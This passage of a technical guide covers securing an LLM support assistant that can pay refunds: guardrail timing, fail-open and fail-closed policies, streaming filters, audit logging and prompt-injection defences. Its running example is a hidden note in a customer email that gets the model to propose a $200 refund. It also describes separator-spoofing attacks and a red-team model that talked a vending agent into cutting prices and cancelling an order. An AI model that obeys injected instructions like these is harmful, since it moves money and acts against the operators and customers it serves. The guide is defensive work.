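This rule still allows some parallel work. The service can check the email while it sends the first model request, because that request leads only to a search of public help articles. The refund function then has to wait until every check has passed. The email check will nearly always have finished by then, but the code must enforce the wait, or an attacker could exploit the occasional slow check. TrueFoundry's gateway similarly checks input in parallel with the model and cancels the model request if the check fails, but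 it always completes the checks on a tool call before the tool runs.

A person can also give the verdict. In OpenAI's design, when the model proposes using a tool that needs approval, the library records an interruption and returns a saved state instead of running the tool. The application collects a decision, and the same run resumes from that state. The shop could require approval for refunds above $100. It should check the order again when the run resumes, because a colleague may have already refunded the customer by phone.

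The same product can run a check either way. LiteLLM's gateway documentation, *Microsoft Purview Guardrail*, shows a data-protection check that runs after the model call in one mode and only writes an audit record in another. An auditor has to read that setting to know whether the check can block anything, because the product's name is the same in both modes.

### A latency budget

Engineers often choose parallel checks to save time, so the size of the saving matters. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report delays for their injection detector, Gate AI. About 90% of requests finish after a fast first stage, and the other 10% need a second analysis that adds about half a second. The mean delay of 104 milliseconds (ms) is therefore not typical of either group.

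Suppose the model takes 500 ms to produce its first token, and the service releases nothing until the check passes. A check that runs before the model delays the first token by the check's full duration, while one that runs in parallel delays it only by the time the check takes beyond 500 ms.

| Percentile | Duration of check | Delay added if it runs first | Delay added if it runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
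| Median | 53 ms | 53 ms | 0 ms |
| 90th | 60 ms | 60 ms | 0 ms |
| 95th | 571 ms | 571 ms | 71 ms |
| 99th | 612 ms | 612 ms | 112 ms |

Running controls in parallel saves 53 ms on a typical request, which few people would notice. It saves 500 ms on a slow request, which many people would notice, so a latency budget based only on the median would leave out most of the benefit.

A budget for one model request also understates the delay for a task that needs several. The assistant makes three requests per email. If each request had an independent 10% chance of a slow check, 27% of emails would have at least one slow check (1 − 0.9³). The real share is probably lower, because each request repeats the text of the one before, and an email that is hard to classify once is likely to be hard again.

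None of this matters much for the support assistant, because a customer waiting for an email won't notice an extra half-second, or even two seconds. The shop can run every check first and avoid the complications of parallel work. Delays would matter more if the shop added a live chat window to its website.

Other published figures are lower but not comparable. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a median of 39 ms and a 95th percentile of 76 ms for a two-stage filter on an Intel processor and a Huawei accelerator, measured on 130 prompts. That filter screens for unsafe requests in Chinese, including questions about the law, which is a different task from finding a hidden note in an email. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a median of 14.3 ms for its small model, compared with 14.7 to 243 ms for fourteen other guard models in the same test. Microsoft's documentation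 gives about 50 to 100 ms per enforcement point.

Oblakov and colleagues also give the best reason for caution. When they changed only the serving software's configuration, the same model took 32.75 ms, more than twice as long. They conclude that ratios within one test are comparable but that absolute values don't carry over to other setups. By that standard, Goehausen and Sousa's statement that Gate AI has the lowest mean latency among published competitors is weak evidence, since they took the competitors' figures from papers that used other hardware. Their own figures, measured on warmed-up servers, leave out cold starts and sudden queues, both of which would lengthen the slow cluster.

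Latency measurements should also cover every step of the check. In Chen's system, a prompt that needed the second stage took 89 ms in total, but the main model took only 22 ms of that. The first stage and the transfer of data between components took the rest. An operator that budgeted 22 ms for the whole check would be wrong by a factor of four. A latency requirement should be based only on what the operator measures on its own servers, at its own peak load and with emails of realistic length.

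### When a check breaks or times out

Every check will sometimes crash or time out, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens then. The service can fail open, which lets the request through without the check's result, or fail closed, which blocks it.

Microsoft's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message in the response field that normally holds the filter's results. An application that never reads that field will treat unfiltered text as approved. To fail closed, the shop's code has to check for the error and treat the text as unchecked.

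Whether a request fails open or closed should depend on the action involved. If everything failed closed, a ten-minute outage of one detector would stop the assistant from answering about 2,300 emails. If everything failed open, an attacker could wait for an outage or try to cause one by flooding the detector.

| Action | If the check gives no verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the public help articles | Fail open | The search changes nothing and reveals nothing private |
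| Draft a reply for staff to edit | Fail open, with a warning on the draft | A person will read it before it leaves |
| Email a reply to the customer | Fail closed: retry, then send a fixed acknowledgement | The shop cannot recall an email |
| Pay a refund | Fail closed: hold it for staff | The money may be unrecoverable |

A service that fails closed can hold a customer's request for later instead of refusing it. If one email in ten led to a refund, the ten-minute outage would leave about 230 refunds in a queue, and staff could release them the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends that agents doing cybersecurity work fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable, and the advice suits payments equally well.

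The time limit needs as much thought as the policy. Suppose the shop gave Gate AI 200 ms to answer and let requests through after that. Nearly all the fast checks would finish, and the dashboard would show about 90% of requests screened, but the second stage would in effect be switched off. The unscreened 10% would be the requests that the first stage had passed on for further analysis, which is probably where the more subtle attacks are. The limit should be longer than the slow path, which takes about 700 ms on the published figures, and the service should count every timeout as a failure of the control.

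### Checking a reply while it streams

Chat services often stream a reply, showing text as the model produces it. By the time a check runs on the complete reply, the customer may have already read part of it.

The usual solution is to hold each chunk of output in a buffer and release it only if it passes a check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default mode on Amazon Bedrock. In the alternative, asynchronous mode, the customer receives each chunk immediately, so a failed check blocks only the chunks that follow. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information, because the customer has already received it.

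A larger buffer needs fewer checks but delays the first text for longer. Suppose the model generates 250 characters a second and each check takes 50 ms. A 50-character buffer, the default that AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives for its agents, takes 200 ms to fill, so the first text appears about 250 ms late. Later checks add no delay because they finish while the next chunk is filling. A 1,000-character reply needs 20 checks with this buffer and only two with a 500-character buffer, but the larger buffer would make the customer wait about two seconds to see anything. Buffer sizes from different products need converting to the same unit before they are compared, since Kong's example buffer of 50 is in tokens, which is roughly 200 characters in English.

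Checking small chunks separately can also miss content that is split between them. If a 16-digit card number spans two chunks, both may pass because neither contains the whole number. The service can prevent this by withholding the last 15 characters of each chunk and checking them again with the next, so that an unfinished card number always stays in the buffer. Harm that depends on meaning has no fixed length, so the service should check for it in the whole reply so far each time, which takes more compute.

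With asynchronous filtering, Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Many support replies are shorter than that, so the customer could receive the whole reply before the warning arrives. The application then has to remove text from the screen, which does little good if the customer has already read it. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing, and the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

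The support assistant replies by email, so it can check each finished reply as a whole and needs no buffer. In any service, streamed or not, a tool call should wait until the model has finished writing it, because a check cannot approve an incomplete instruction, such as a half-written refund.

### A small-business platform and the support assistant

*Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete deployment of a platform that lets small companies set up support chatbots without writing code. The platform runs the chatbots on inexpensive machines in several places. The test customer was All Table Sports Australia, an online retailer whose chatbot answers questions about products and policies.

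The platform puts controls at three points. When a company uploads documents, software removes obvious personal data from them. When a customer asks a question, an existing detector called GenTel-Shield examines the question and the retrieved documents, and blocks anything it classifies as malicious before the model receives it. The system prompt also contains "guard prompts", rules for recognising and refusing attempts to override the chatbot's instructions.

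Xie and colleagues tested the design with 250 ordinary customer queries and 250 attacks. The detector alone caught about 82% of the attacks, the guard prompts alone at least 99.6%, and the two together all of them. The attacks came from a fixed published collection, and the researchers had repeatedly tested and refined the guard prompts against known attack patterns, so the near-perfect result may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Their published guard prompt also addresses only the user's input, not retrieved documents.

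The delay that the detector adds is unknown, because the timing tests covered only the bare model and the guard prompts. The results are labelled in seconds and run from 243 to 688, which is hardly plausible for one answer. Their ratios suggest that the guard prompts lengthened processing by 3% to 13%. Connections between the platform's machines take 60 to 200 ms, so if the detector runs on a different machine from the chatbot, the network could add more delay than examining the text does.

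This is a reasonable design for a chatbot that only answers questions, and Xie and colleagues state that the platform is not for high-stakes autonomous decisions. The shop's assistant pays out money, so its most important control is a check in the refund function that uses the order's own data. The design has no such check, so if the shop copied it, an attack that got past the detector and the guard prompts would reach the payment system. The shop also needs to inspect tool results, which a question-answering chatbot may not have.

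The retailer uploads its product descriptions in advance, so the platform has time to screen them. The shop can do the same with its help articles, but its riskiest text is the email itself, which comes from a stranger and enters the context within seconds.

The shop should also respond to detections differently from the platform. The platform blocks a flagged question, which is a small loss when the customer can rephrase it. But a customer who emails about a cracked kettle and gets a refusal has a real complaint and nowhere to take it. The shop should send flagged emails to a member of staff, or let the assistant answer them from the help articles with the refund function switched off.

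## What to log and how to protect the logs

The service assembles context for each request, and that context exists only while the request runs. If the shop discovers a month later that it refunded $200 on a $9 cable, running the model again may give a different answer, and the payment system's entry will look like any other refund. Staff can investigate using only what the service logged at the time, so the shop has to choose which fields to log before anything goes wrong.

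### The fields of one record

The table lists what a record of one model request should contain. The last column gives the matching field name from the *Gen AI* list published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software records. An operator that uses these names can change its monitoring product without rewriting its logs.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it | OpenTelemetry field |
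|---|---|---|
| Time | Puts events from different servers in order | Standard time stamp |
| Authenticated user | Connects the request to an account | None in this list |
| Session identifier | Gathers every request in one customer's case | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Trace identifier | Links the three model requests, the search and the refund that one email caused | Standard trace ID |
| Exact model version | Shows whether a problem began with a new model | `gen_ai.response.model` |
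| System prompt version | Identifies the instructions the model had that day | `gen_ai.prompt.name`, which has no version |
| Retrieved documents | Narrows down where a hostile instruction came from | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Tool name and arguments | Shows exactly what the model proposed | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Detector scores | Separates an attack that scored low from one that no detector examined | None specific to detectors |
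| Policy decision | Identifies the rule that allowed or refused the action | None |
| Approval | Identifies who accepted the action, and when | None |
| Token counts | Reveal unusually long inputs and runaway loops | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| Outcome | Establishes whether any money moved | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, in part |

According to Fiddler AI's *How to Build Audit-Ready LLM Logging for HIPAA, SOC 2, and GDPR*, a monitoring vendor's guide, gateway logs usually attribute every call to a shared service account or a single API key, so an auditor can't identify the person behind it. To fill in the user field, the shop's application has to send the identifier of the customer whose case it is handling with each request. It should also record how it verified the customer, because anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email.

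OWASP's *C9*, advice from 2018 on logging in ordinary software, lists session IDs among the things not to log. In many web applications, a session ID works like a temporary password, so anyone who copies it from a log can act as the customer. The shop can log a case number instead, which links the records without giving access to anything.

The log needs both the model name in the request and the version that answered, because operators often ask for a model by a general name and the supplier decides which version answers. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two. In its example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4". If the shop logged only the requested name, a change of model wouldn't appear in its records. FINOS's *AI System Observability* recommends also logging the versions of datasets, key software libraries and other components active at the time, since an update to any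 of them can change the service's behaviour.

OWASP's *Input threats* has the most detailed advice on retrieved documents. It recommends recording the identifier and a hash of each passage that entered the context, along with its rank, the permissions and filters under which the search ran, and the version of the search index. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and any change to the text changes it completely. An investigator can use these records to tell whether the model invented a refund rule or read it in a help article, and can trace the article to whoever saved it. This works only if the shop also keeps old versions of its articles, because a hash cannot be turned back into the text. The shop also needs to keep old versions of the system prompt, because a version number in the log is useless if nobody can find the prompt it refers to.

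TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* also lists the model's reasoning, meaning how it reached its decision. Many models produce a written explanation of their steps, which can be worth recording where the supplier provides it. But OWASP warns that this text is model output and may not match the computation that produced the answer. An investigator should treat a sentence such as "the supervisor approved $200" as a clue that the note was in the context, then look for the note.

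The log should also record events that aren't part of any single request. OWASP's list includes new model versions, changes to prompts and safeguards, and every addition, change or deletion in the document store that the service searches. If wrong refunds begin, staff can then check the log for changes made shortly before.

### How far the OpenTelemetry conventions go

OpenTelemetry records each step of a task as a span, a timed entry with its own fields, and links the spans in a trace. Handling the email about the cable would produce spans for the model requests, the search and any tool that ran. This structure suits an LLM service well. The list covers the model, the documents, the tools and the tokens.

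It was designed for observing software, though, and an audit log also has to show who was responsible for an action. The generative AI list has no field for the authenticated user, the policy decision or the approval. Its evaluation fields hold grades for the model's replies, such as a relevance score. An operator could use them for detector scores too, but would still need fields for the threshold and the detector's version. The shop has to add all these missing fields itself. A tool that exports only the standard fields would leave out most of what an auditor needs to judge whether the controls worked.

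The field names are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* had the status "Development" in April 2026, and the project has since moved all of its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. It has also replaced `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` with `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. Libraries built for version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep their old names unless the developer opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in the same service may use different names for the same number. A search for only one of those names across six months of logs would miss some records without warning. The shop should write a schema version into each record and translate old names as the records arrive.

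### One complete record

This record describes the second model request for the $9 cable email. The hidden note made the model propose a $200 refund, which the shop's policy engine refused. The policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. Fields beginning with "shop" are the shop's own, all the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened to fit.

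```json
{
  "schema_version": "3.2",
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:07:31.482Z",
  "trace_id": "7be31f0a94c24d0e8f6a5b1c2d3e4f50",
  "span_id": "c41d7e90ab325f18",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "case-58213",
  "shop.user.id": "cust-40417",
  "shop.user.verified_by": "sender domain signature",
  "shop.service.id": "support-assistant-prod",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
  "gen_ai.provider.name": "example-supplier",
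  "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "example-model-2026-10-14",
  "gen_ai.response.id": "resp-9f27c1",
  "gen_ai.prompt.name": "refund-support",
  "shop.prompt.version": "41",
  "shop.input.email_id": "email-77120934",
  "shop.input.keyed_hash": "b81f02c6...",
  "gen_ai.retrieval.documents": [
    {"id": "help-112", "score": 0.91, "shop.hash": "4e7ad913..."},
    {"id": "help-087", "score": 0.84, "shop.hash": "a05c6be2..."}
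  ],
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "pay_refund",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-2",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"order": "ord-90311", "amount_usd": 200.00},
  "shop.detector": {"name": "email-injection", "version": "7",
    "status": "completed", "score": 0.34, "threshold": 0.80},
  "shop.policy": {"version": "18", "decision": "deny",
    "rule": "refund_not_above_order_price", "order_price_usd": 9.00},
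  "shop.approval": {"required": false, "approver": null},
  "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 7940,
  "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 46,
  "shop.outcome": "refund refused; email sent to staff queue",
  "shop.content.ref": "vault-6614",
  "shop.content.reason": "policy_denied",
  "shop.previous_hash": "19d3f7a8...",
  "shop.record_hash": "e2604cbb..."
}
```

The detector missed the attack, scoring the email 0.34 against a threshold of 0.80. If the service had recorded only "clean", staff could not look for other emails that scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Logging the detector's status also lets staff distinguish a check that timed out from one that found nothing.

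The approval field is empty because the policy engine refused the refund without requesting staff approval. If a staff member later approves the correct $9, the service writes a new record with the same trace identifier and the approver's ID, and never fills in the old one. For a refund that goes through, the outcome should include the payment system's reference number so that an investigator can match the two systems' entries.

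### Full text or metadata only

The record contains only metadata about the request and a pointer to a separate store that holds the text of the email and the model's reply. The most important choice in designing the log is whether that store should contain every prompt and reply, only some of them, or none.

Logging the full text makes it possible to reconstruct what happened. The metadata above shows that the model proposed $200 for a $9 order, but not why. The cause could have been an injection, a misread order or a badly written help article. The article hashes might rule out the help article, but somebody has to read what the model received to distinguish the other two. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells operators to capture prompts and completions. A US military security requirement, *The API must audit request and response details*, applies the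 same principle to interfaces between programs in general, and includes the body of each message. HITRUST, whose certification is common in American healthcare, also has a requirement on logging AI inputs and outputs, on condition that the organisation protects and sanitises the logs.

A full-text log is a second copy of everything customers have told the shop. People who complain about a kettle mention their home address, a scalded hand or a card number, and tool results add order histories. The shop's main customer database probably has strict access rules, whereas developers routinely open the logs to fix bugs. *Securing application logging*, the British Home Office's 2023 guidance, objects to logging full requests and responses because people with access to the logging platform may have no legal right to see the personal data in them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large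 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats logs as a separate place from which data can leak, and includes insiders with access to logs among its attackers. Controls on the model or on document search do not protect the logs.

A March 2026 draft of the logging chapter in OWASP's verification standard, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, requires services to log security metadata for every interaction "without logging prompt or response content by default". At a higher level of assurance, the draft permits logging full content only when the service detects a security-relevant event, such as a triggered filter or a suspected injection, or when the user has explicitly consented and there is a documented legal basis.

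The March draft should not be cited by requirement number, because the numbering has since changed. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* gives version 1.0 as the latest stable release, with logging in chapter 12 rather than 13. In June 2026, project co-leader RicoKomenda (2026) moved a dozen requirements from other chapters into this one in *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, including records of detector scores, search results and agents' actions. The rule on when to store content was 13.1.8 in the March draft, but after the June change 12.1.8 was a rule about recording the exact model that a supplier hosts. A contract should quote the wording of 1.0 and include the version in the reference, in the form "v1.0-C12" followed by the section and requirement numbers.

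Products differ just as much. *LLM logging*, the rules of the developer-software company GitLab, forbids logging user inputs and full prompts without explicit permission and uses a setting to turn on detailed logs. Cloudflare's gateway stores prompts and replies by default. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) introduced a header, an extra line the application adds to a request, that turns off storage of the text. The remaining metadata includes token counts, model, status, cost and duration. This is enough to check a bill, but it lacks the user, the documents and the policy decision, so turning off content storage does not by itself produce the record printed above.

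Storing content only when a security event fires is a serious weakness because the events come from the same controls that the attacker is trying to get past. Suppose 1,000 emails carry a hidden note, the controls catch 900, and the other 100 lead to false refunds. The shop would have the full text of the 900 attacks that failed but not of the 100 that succeeded, which its staff most need to read.

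The log can reduce the loss by referring to records in other systems. The shop already keeps customers' emails in its support mailbox, under that system's own access rules, so the log needs only the email's identifier. Old versions of the help articles and system prompt are also stored separately. However, the model's output and the converted text of the email are not stored anywhere else, and the conversion turned an invisible note into ordinary text.

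The shop's best course is probably to keep all content for a short period, such as 30 days, in an encrypted store that few people can open. A security event, a customer's complaint or an odd pattern in the accounts would extend the period for the requests concerned. Keeping everything for that period allows time for slower checks and the monthly accounts to reveal attacks that the inline controls missed. However, it does not meet the March draft's stricter rule, which allows full content to be kept only after an event or with consent and a legal basis. An operator bound by a similar rule in a contract would need the customer to agree to an exception.

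### Traceability and data minimisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act conflict less over logging than people often suppose. The GDPR principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. *Is an AI Retrieving a Document a Recordable Data Access Event?*, an article by the security vendor Kiteworks, notes that the GDPR's definition of processing includes both recording and retrieval. Fetching a customer's file and writing the result to a log are therefore both processing, and each needs a lawful basis.

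The AI Act does not require operators to log every prompt, and data protection law takes precedence over its rules on how long to keep logs. An operator can therefore identify the questions an investigator or authority will have to answer, and store the data needed to answer them. For the refund assistant, the metadata, plus full text kept for a short period, should be enough. A credit assistant needs more, because a rejected applicant may complain after four months that the model misread a payslip, and version numbers alone will not show whether it did. Keeping the relevant passage of the payslip and the model's assessment is easier to justify than keeping the entire conversation, which may include the applicant's account of a divorce.

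The possibility of needing full text one day is a weak justification for keeping it under the GDPR. The operator has a stronger justification if it can name the investigations that the text supports, the people who may read it and the date it will be deleted.

### What redaction and hashing can do

Redaction software finds personal data and secrets in a text and replaces them before the service writes the log. The March draft of AISVS includes redaction among its basic requirements. The software works best on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, email addresses and access keys. If it replaces each value with a label such as "card 1" and uses the same label whenever that value recurs, an investigator can follow the text without seeing the value.

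Much personal information has no fixed format. Pattern matching will miss a phrase like "the woman in the wheelchair at the end of our road", which could identify her to her neighbours. Even with easier items, small error rates add up. If one in ten of the shop's 330,000 daily emails contained a card number or an address and the software caught 99% of them, about 330 would reach the log every day and 60,000 over six months. Redaction therefore reduces the risk from a log, but a redacted log still needs the same protection as other personal data.

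Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a hidden note tells the assistant to send a refund to a different account, the account number is the best lead to the thief, but the software may remove it because it looks like customer data. OpenTelemetry also lets libraries truncate messages to save space, which could cut off an instruction that an attacker put at the end of a long email. The shop could exempt flagged emails from redaction and truncation, since it already keeps them in the restricted store.

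Hashing instead removes the whole text from the log. Data443, which sells software that controls AI agents, argues that logs should contain the decision and a verifiable hash, but not the body of the prompt. If a customer later produces an email and claims that the assistant approved it, the shop can hash that email and compare the result with the logged hash. But a hash can only confirm a text that somebody already has. It also doesn't help to find similar attacks, because two hostile emails that differ in one order number have unrelated hashes.

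Hashing also does not always hide the original value. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds, so anyone with the log could recover a hashed phone number by trying every possibility. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key stored away from the log, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The printed record uses a keyed hash of the email address. Under the GDPR, that hash still counts as personal data while the shop can connect it to a customer.

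Metadata can contain content. The refund tool's arguments are an order number and an amount, but an email tool's arguments include the full text of the email. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments, tool results and search queries may all contain sensitive information. An operator that has switched off prompt logging should check those three fields before describing its logs as metadata only.

### Making changes visible

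A thief with access to the payment system may also have access to the log, and so may an employee who approved the wrong refund. A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, and its own hash covers that value along with everything else:

hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and the bars mean the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. If somebody changes the amount in record 500 from $200 to $20, the record no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in record 501. If they delete record 500, the copy in record 501 doesn't match the hash of record 499.

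However, somebody who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash from record 500 onwards, making the chain consistent again. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because it leaves no later record with a mismatched hash. Regularly copying the newest hash to a place that the log's administrators cannot change protects against both.

| Change to the log | With the chain alone | With the newest hash also stored elsewhere |
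|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete record 500 | Visible | Visible |
| Edit record 500 and recalculate all later hashes | Not visible | Visible |
| Delete the last 50 records | Not visible | Visible, if the shop stored a hash after writing them |
| Stop the service from writing a record at all | Not visible | Not visible |

At twelve requests a second, copying the hash once a minute leaves at most about 700 records exposed at a time. If several servers write logs, each can keep its own chain, but the shop then has to store each chain's newest hash.

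The separate copy also needs trustworthy timestamps. OWASP describes signed receipts, in which software signs a hash of the input, the output and the processing context, and an independent time-stamping authority confirms the time of signing. This prevents whoever holds the signing key from backdating a receipt. OWASP says signing the reply alone proves little for a language model, because the same input can produce different replies. The receipt has to link the reply to the input, the model version and the settings that produced it. If receipts must remain verifiable for many years, OWASP also advises planning for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge.

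None of these methods can verify that a record was true when the service wrote it. If an attacker controls the code that writes the log, the chain will preserve false entries along with true ones. This is another reason for the payment code, rather than the model, to record the refund's outcome.

An attacker can also use hostile text to corrupt a log without having access to it. In a plain text log with one event per line, an email containing a line break and a convincing time stamp can create what looks like a separate entry. OWASP advised in 2018 that characters such as line breaks be encoded before they are logged. In a structured format like the one above, the software that writes the record does this automatically, unless developers assemble the text by hand.

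Hash chains complicate deletion, which the GDPR can require. Removing one customer's text from the middle of a chain would look like tampering. The shop can avoid this by storing the text outside the chain, encrypted with a different key for each request, and putting only a keyed hash and a pointer in the record. To delete a customer's text, it destroys the encryption key for that request, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. When the oldest records expire, the shop keeps the hash of the last expired record as a starting point for checking the rest.

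### Access and retention

The service should be able to add records but not read, change or delete them. OWASP recommends storage that the agent cannot modify, since a manipulated model with a file-editing tool could otherwise erase the records of its actions. Staff who investigate refunds need to search the metadata. They should need a case number and a colleague's approval to open the stored text, and the system should log each time they open it. The people who administer the log should not also administer refunds.

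The settings that control logging need the same protection as the logs. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, an individual request to the company's gateway can override the default logging setting. This is convenient for a developer handling sensitive text, but it also lets a compromised application stop its own prompts from being stored. The shop should lock the setting centrally, or at least record every request that overrides it.

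Retention periods should differ by type of data. Microsoft warns that its log tables keep data for 30 days by default, which is too short for investigating events from three months ago. It recommends keeping data searchable for 90 to 180 days, with cheaper storage for up to twelve years in total. Operators subject to the AI Act's six-month minimum need slightly more than 180 days. Article 12 of the Act doesn't set a multi-year retention period, although OWASP's guidance suggests that it does. Operators may have other reasons to keep records that long.

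The refund assistant is not subject to the minimum, but six months is a sensible period for its metadata. Once an investigation starts, staff must be able to suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records, or the system may delete evidence they are still reviewing.

### How much space the logs need

The printed record takes just under 2 KB when its hashes are written out in full. The 7,940-token input it describes is about 32 KB of English text. At 1,000,000 model requests a day, the totals are as follows.

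| What the shop keeps | Added each day | Stored at the end of 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every request | 2 GB | 0.37 TB |
| Full content for every request | 32 GB | 5.9 TB |
| Full content for every request, deleted after 30 days | 32 GB | 0.96 TB |
| Full content for the 0.5% of requests with a security event | 0.16 GB | 0.03 TB |

The totals are for one copy, so two backups would triple them. Storing repeated text only once could cut the 5.9 TB to roughly a third, because the assistant's three requests for one email contain mostly the same text.

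These are small amounts for a company of this size. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, storing 5.9 TB would cost about $150 a month. Platforms that index every word for quick searching charge far more. At an assumed $2.50 per gigabyte received, they would charge about $2,400 a month for full content and $150 for metadata. The shop can therefore index only the metadata and keep the text in cheap encrypted storage, where staff retrieve it by its pointer. An operator that discards content to save money should do this calculation first. The harm that a leak of six months of customers' emails would cause is a stronger reason to discard it.

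## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text

In the logged example, a rule outside the model refused the $200 refund, but only after the model had read the stranger's note and acted on it. Other defences try to make the model less likely to treat a stranger's text as instructions in the first place. Service operators can apply some of these in the prompt, and model suppliers train others into the model. All of them have to work within the single string of tokens that the model receives.

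### Marking untrusted text

A delimiter is a string that marks where a piece of text begins or ends. The shop could put one before each email and another after it, and state in the system prompt that everything between them is a customer's message and not an instruction. This adds a few dozen tokens to each request. But if the delimiters never change, an attacker who learns them can type the closing one halfway through an email, so that the rest appears to come from the shop. The shop can prevent this by deleting any copies of the delimiters from the email before adding its own.

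Spotlighting extends the marking to the text itself. One form replaces every space in the email with an unusual character, so even a sentence in the middle of a long passage shows where it came from. Another encodes the whole email, for instance in Base64, as a string of letters and digits that doesn't look like a sentence. Marked text can take up to twice as many tokens. Base64 makes text a third longer and usually increases the token count by more than that. Less capable models also make mistakes when they decode it.

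A simpler method, sandwich prompting, repeats the system prompt after the untrusted text because models tend to follow the most recent instruction. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) judges that this helps modestly and does not address indirect injection.

With all these methods, ordinary code can guarantee that the boundary is in the right place, but not that the model will refuse to follow instructions in the untrusted text. The model has to read the email to answer it, so every word still influences the output. Encoding has the same limit, because a model that can decode the complaint can also decode the hidden note.

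### Separators that change with each request

An attacker gains nothing by typing a fake separator if the real one is unpredictable. An earlier method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, randomly picks a pair of separators from a pool of 84 for each request. However, the pool is public, and a separator that the model repeats in a reply stays valid for later requests. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) instead generated a new pair for every request by hashing the time, a session identifier and a random value.

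One attack disguises its spelling and claims urgency. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it succeeded in 88 of 100 runs with the pool and in 38 of 100 with new separators. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's successes fell only from 45 to 38, a difference that could be chance.

Most of the other attack texts had 30 runs per version. Dorzhiev and Liu report a margin of error of ±9 percentage points for these, but the formula they print gives about ±17 when half the attacks succeed. Successes fell from 26 to 4 for an attack that splits its instruction into parts, which is too large a drop to be chance, but the drop from 12 to 6 for an attack that combines several techniques might be chance.

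It is also unclear why the new separators helped. The 88-to-38 attack couldn't have reused a separator, because its wording was fixed and no separator leaked in any run. The new separators' format, a long code after the word BEGIN or END, may have made the boundary clearer to the model. Testing one unchanging separator in the same format would settle the question, but the experiment compared only the two versions.

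Changing the separator is still worth doing, because it takes almost no effort and did not lower the quality of replies to 100 ordinary requests. The shop doesn't need the hashing, since a fresh random string would be just as unpredictable. But it should not treat the separator as a secret within a request, because the model repeated its separators in every run with both versions when an attack asked it to.

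### Ranking text by its source

Markers work better when the model has learned what they mean. An instruction hierarchy gives each part of the context a privilege level, and the supplier trains the model to follow the higher level when instructions conflict. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) names four levels, which the support assistant could use as follows.

| Level | Text in the support assistant |
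|---|---|
| System | Rules for the whole service, such as never revealing payment details |
| Developer | The refund policy and the steps for handling a complaint |
| User | A fixed request, written by the shop, to deal with the next email |
| Tool | The email itself, the help articles and the payment system's answers |

The hidden note's rank depends on where the shop's code puts the email. If the code pastes the email into the user's message, as many simple services do, the note has the same rank as the user's instructions. If the code supplies the email as the result of a tool that reads the mailbox, the note has the lowest rank.

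Even when the model ranks instructions correctly, it still has to judge which requests to act on. The assistant's job is to act on requests in emails, so it can't ignore all of them. It has to accept "please refund my kettle" and reject "refund $200", although both have the same rank. The note can also falsely state that a supervisor approved $200. This is a factual claim rather than an instruction, so a hierarchy of instructions doesn't help the model decide whether to believe it.

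Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI showed how this separation can fail in a real service. They trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with invented details indicating that it came from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, and the attack also achieved its other two goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order.

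Hierarchy training improves behaviour when instructions openly conflict. After OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way, its score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user. It stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed. In ordinary conversation, judges preferred the model's replies to an older model's 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

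An operator can also rank text without training the model. Ahmed and colleagues did this as they assembled the context, ranking retrieved documents below the operator's policy. Together, the ranking, an input filter and an output check reduced the attack success rate across three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%.

### Training on injected examples

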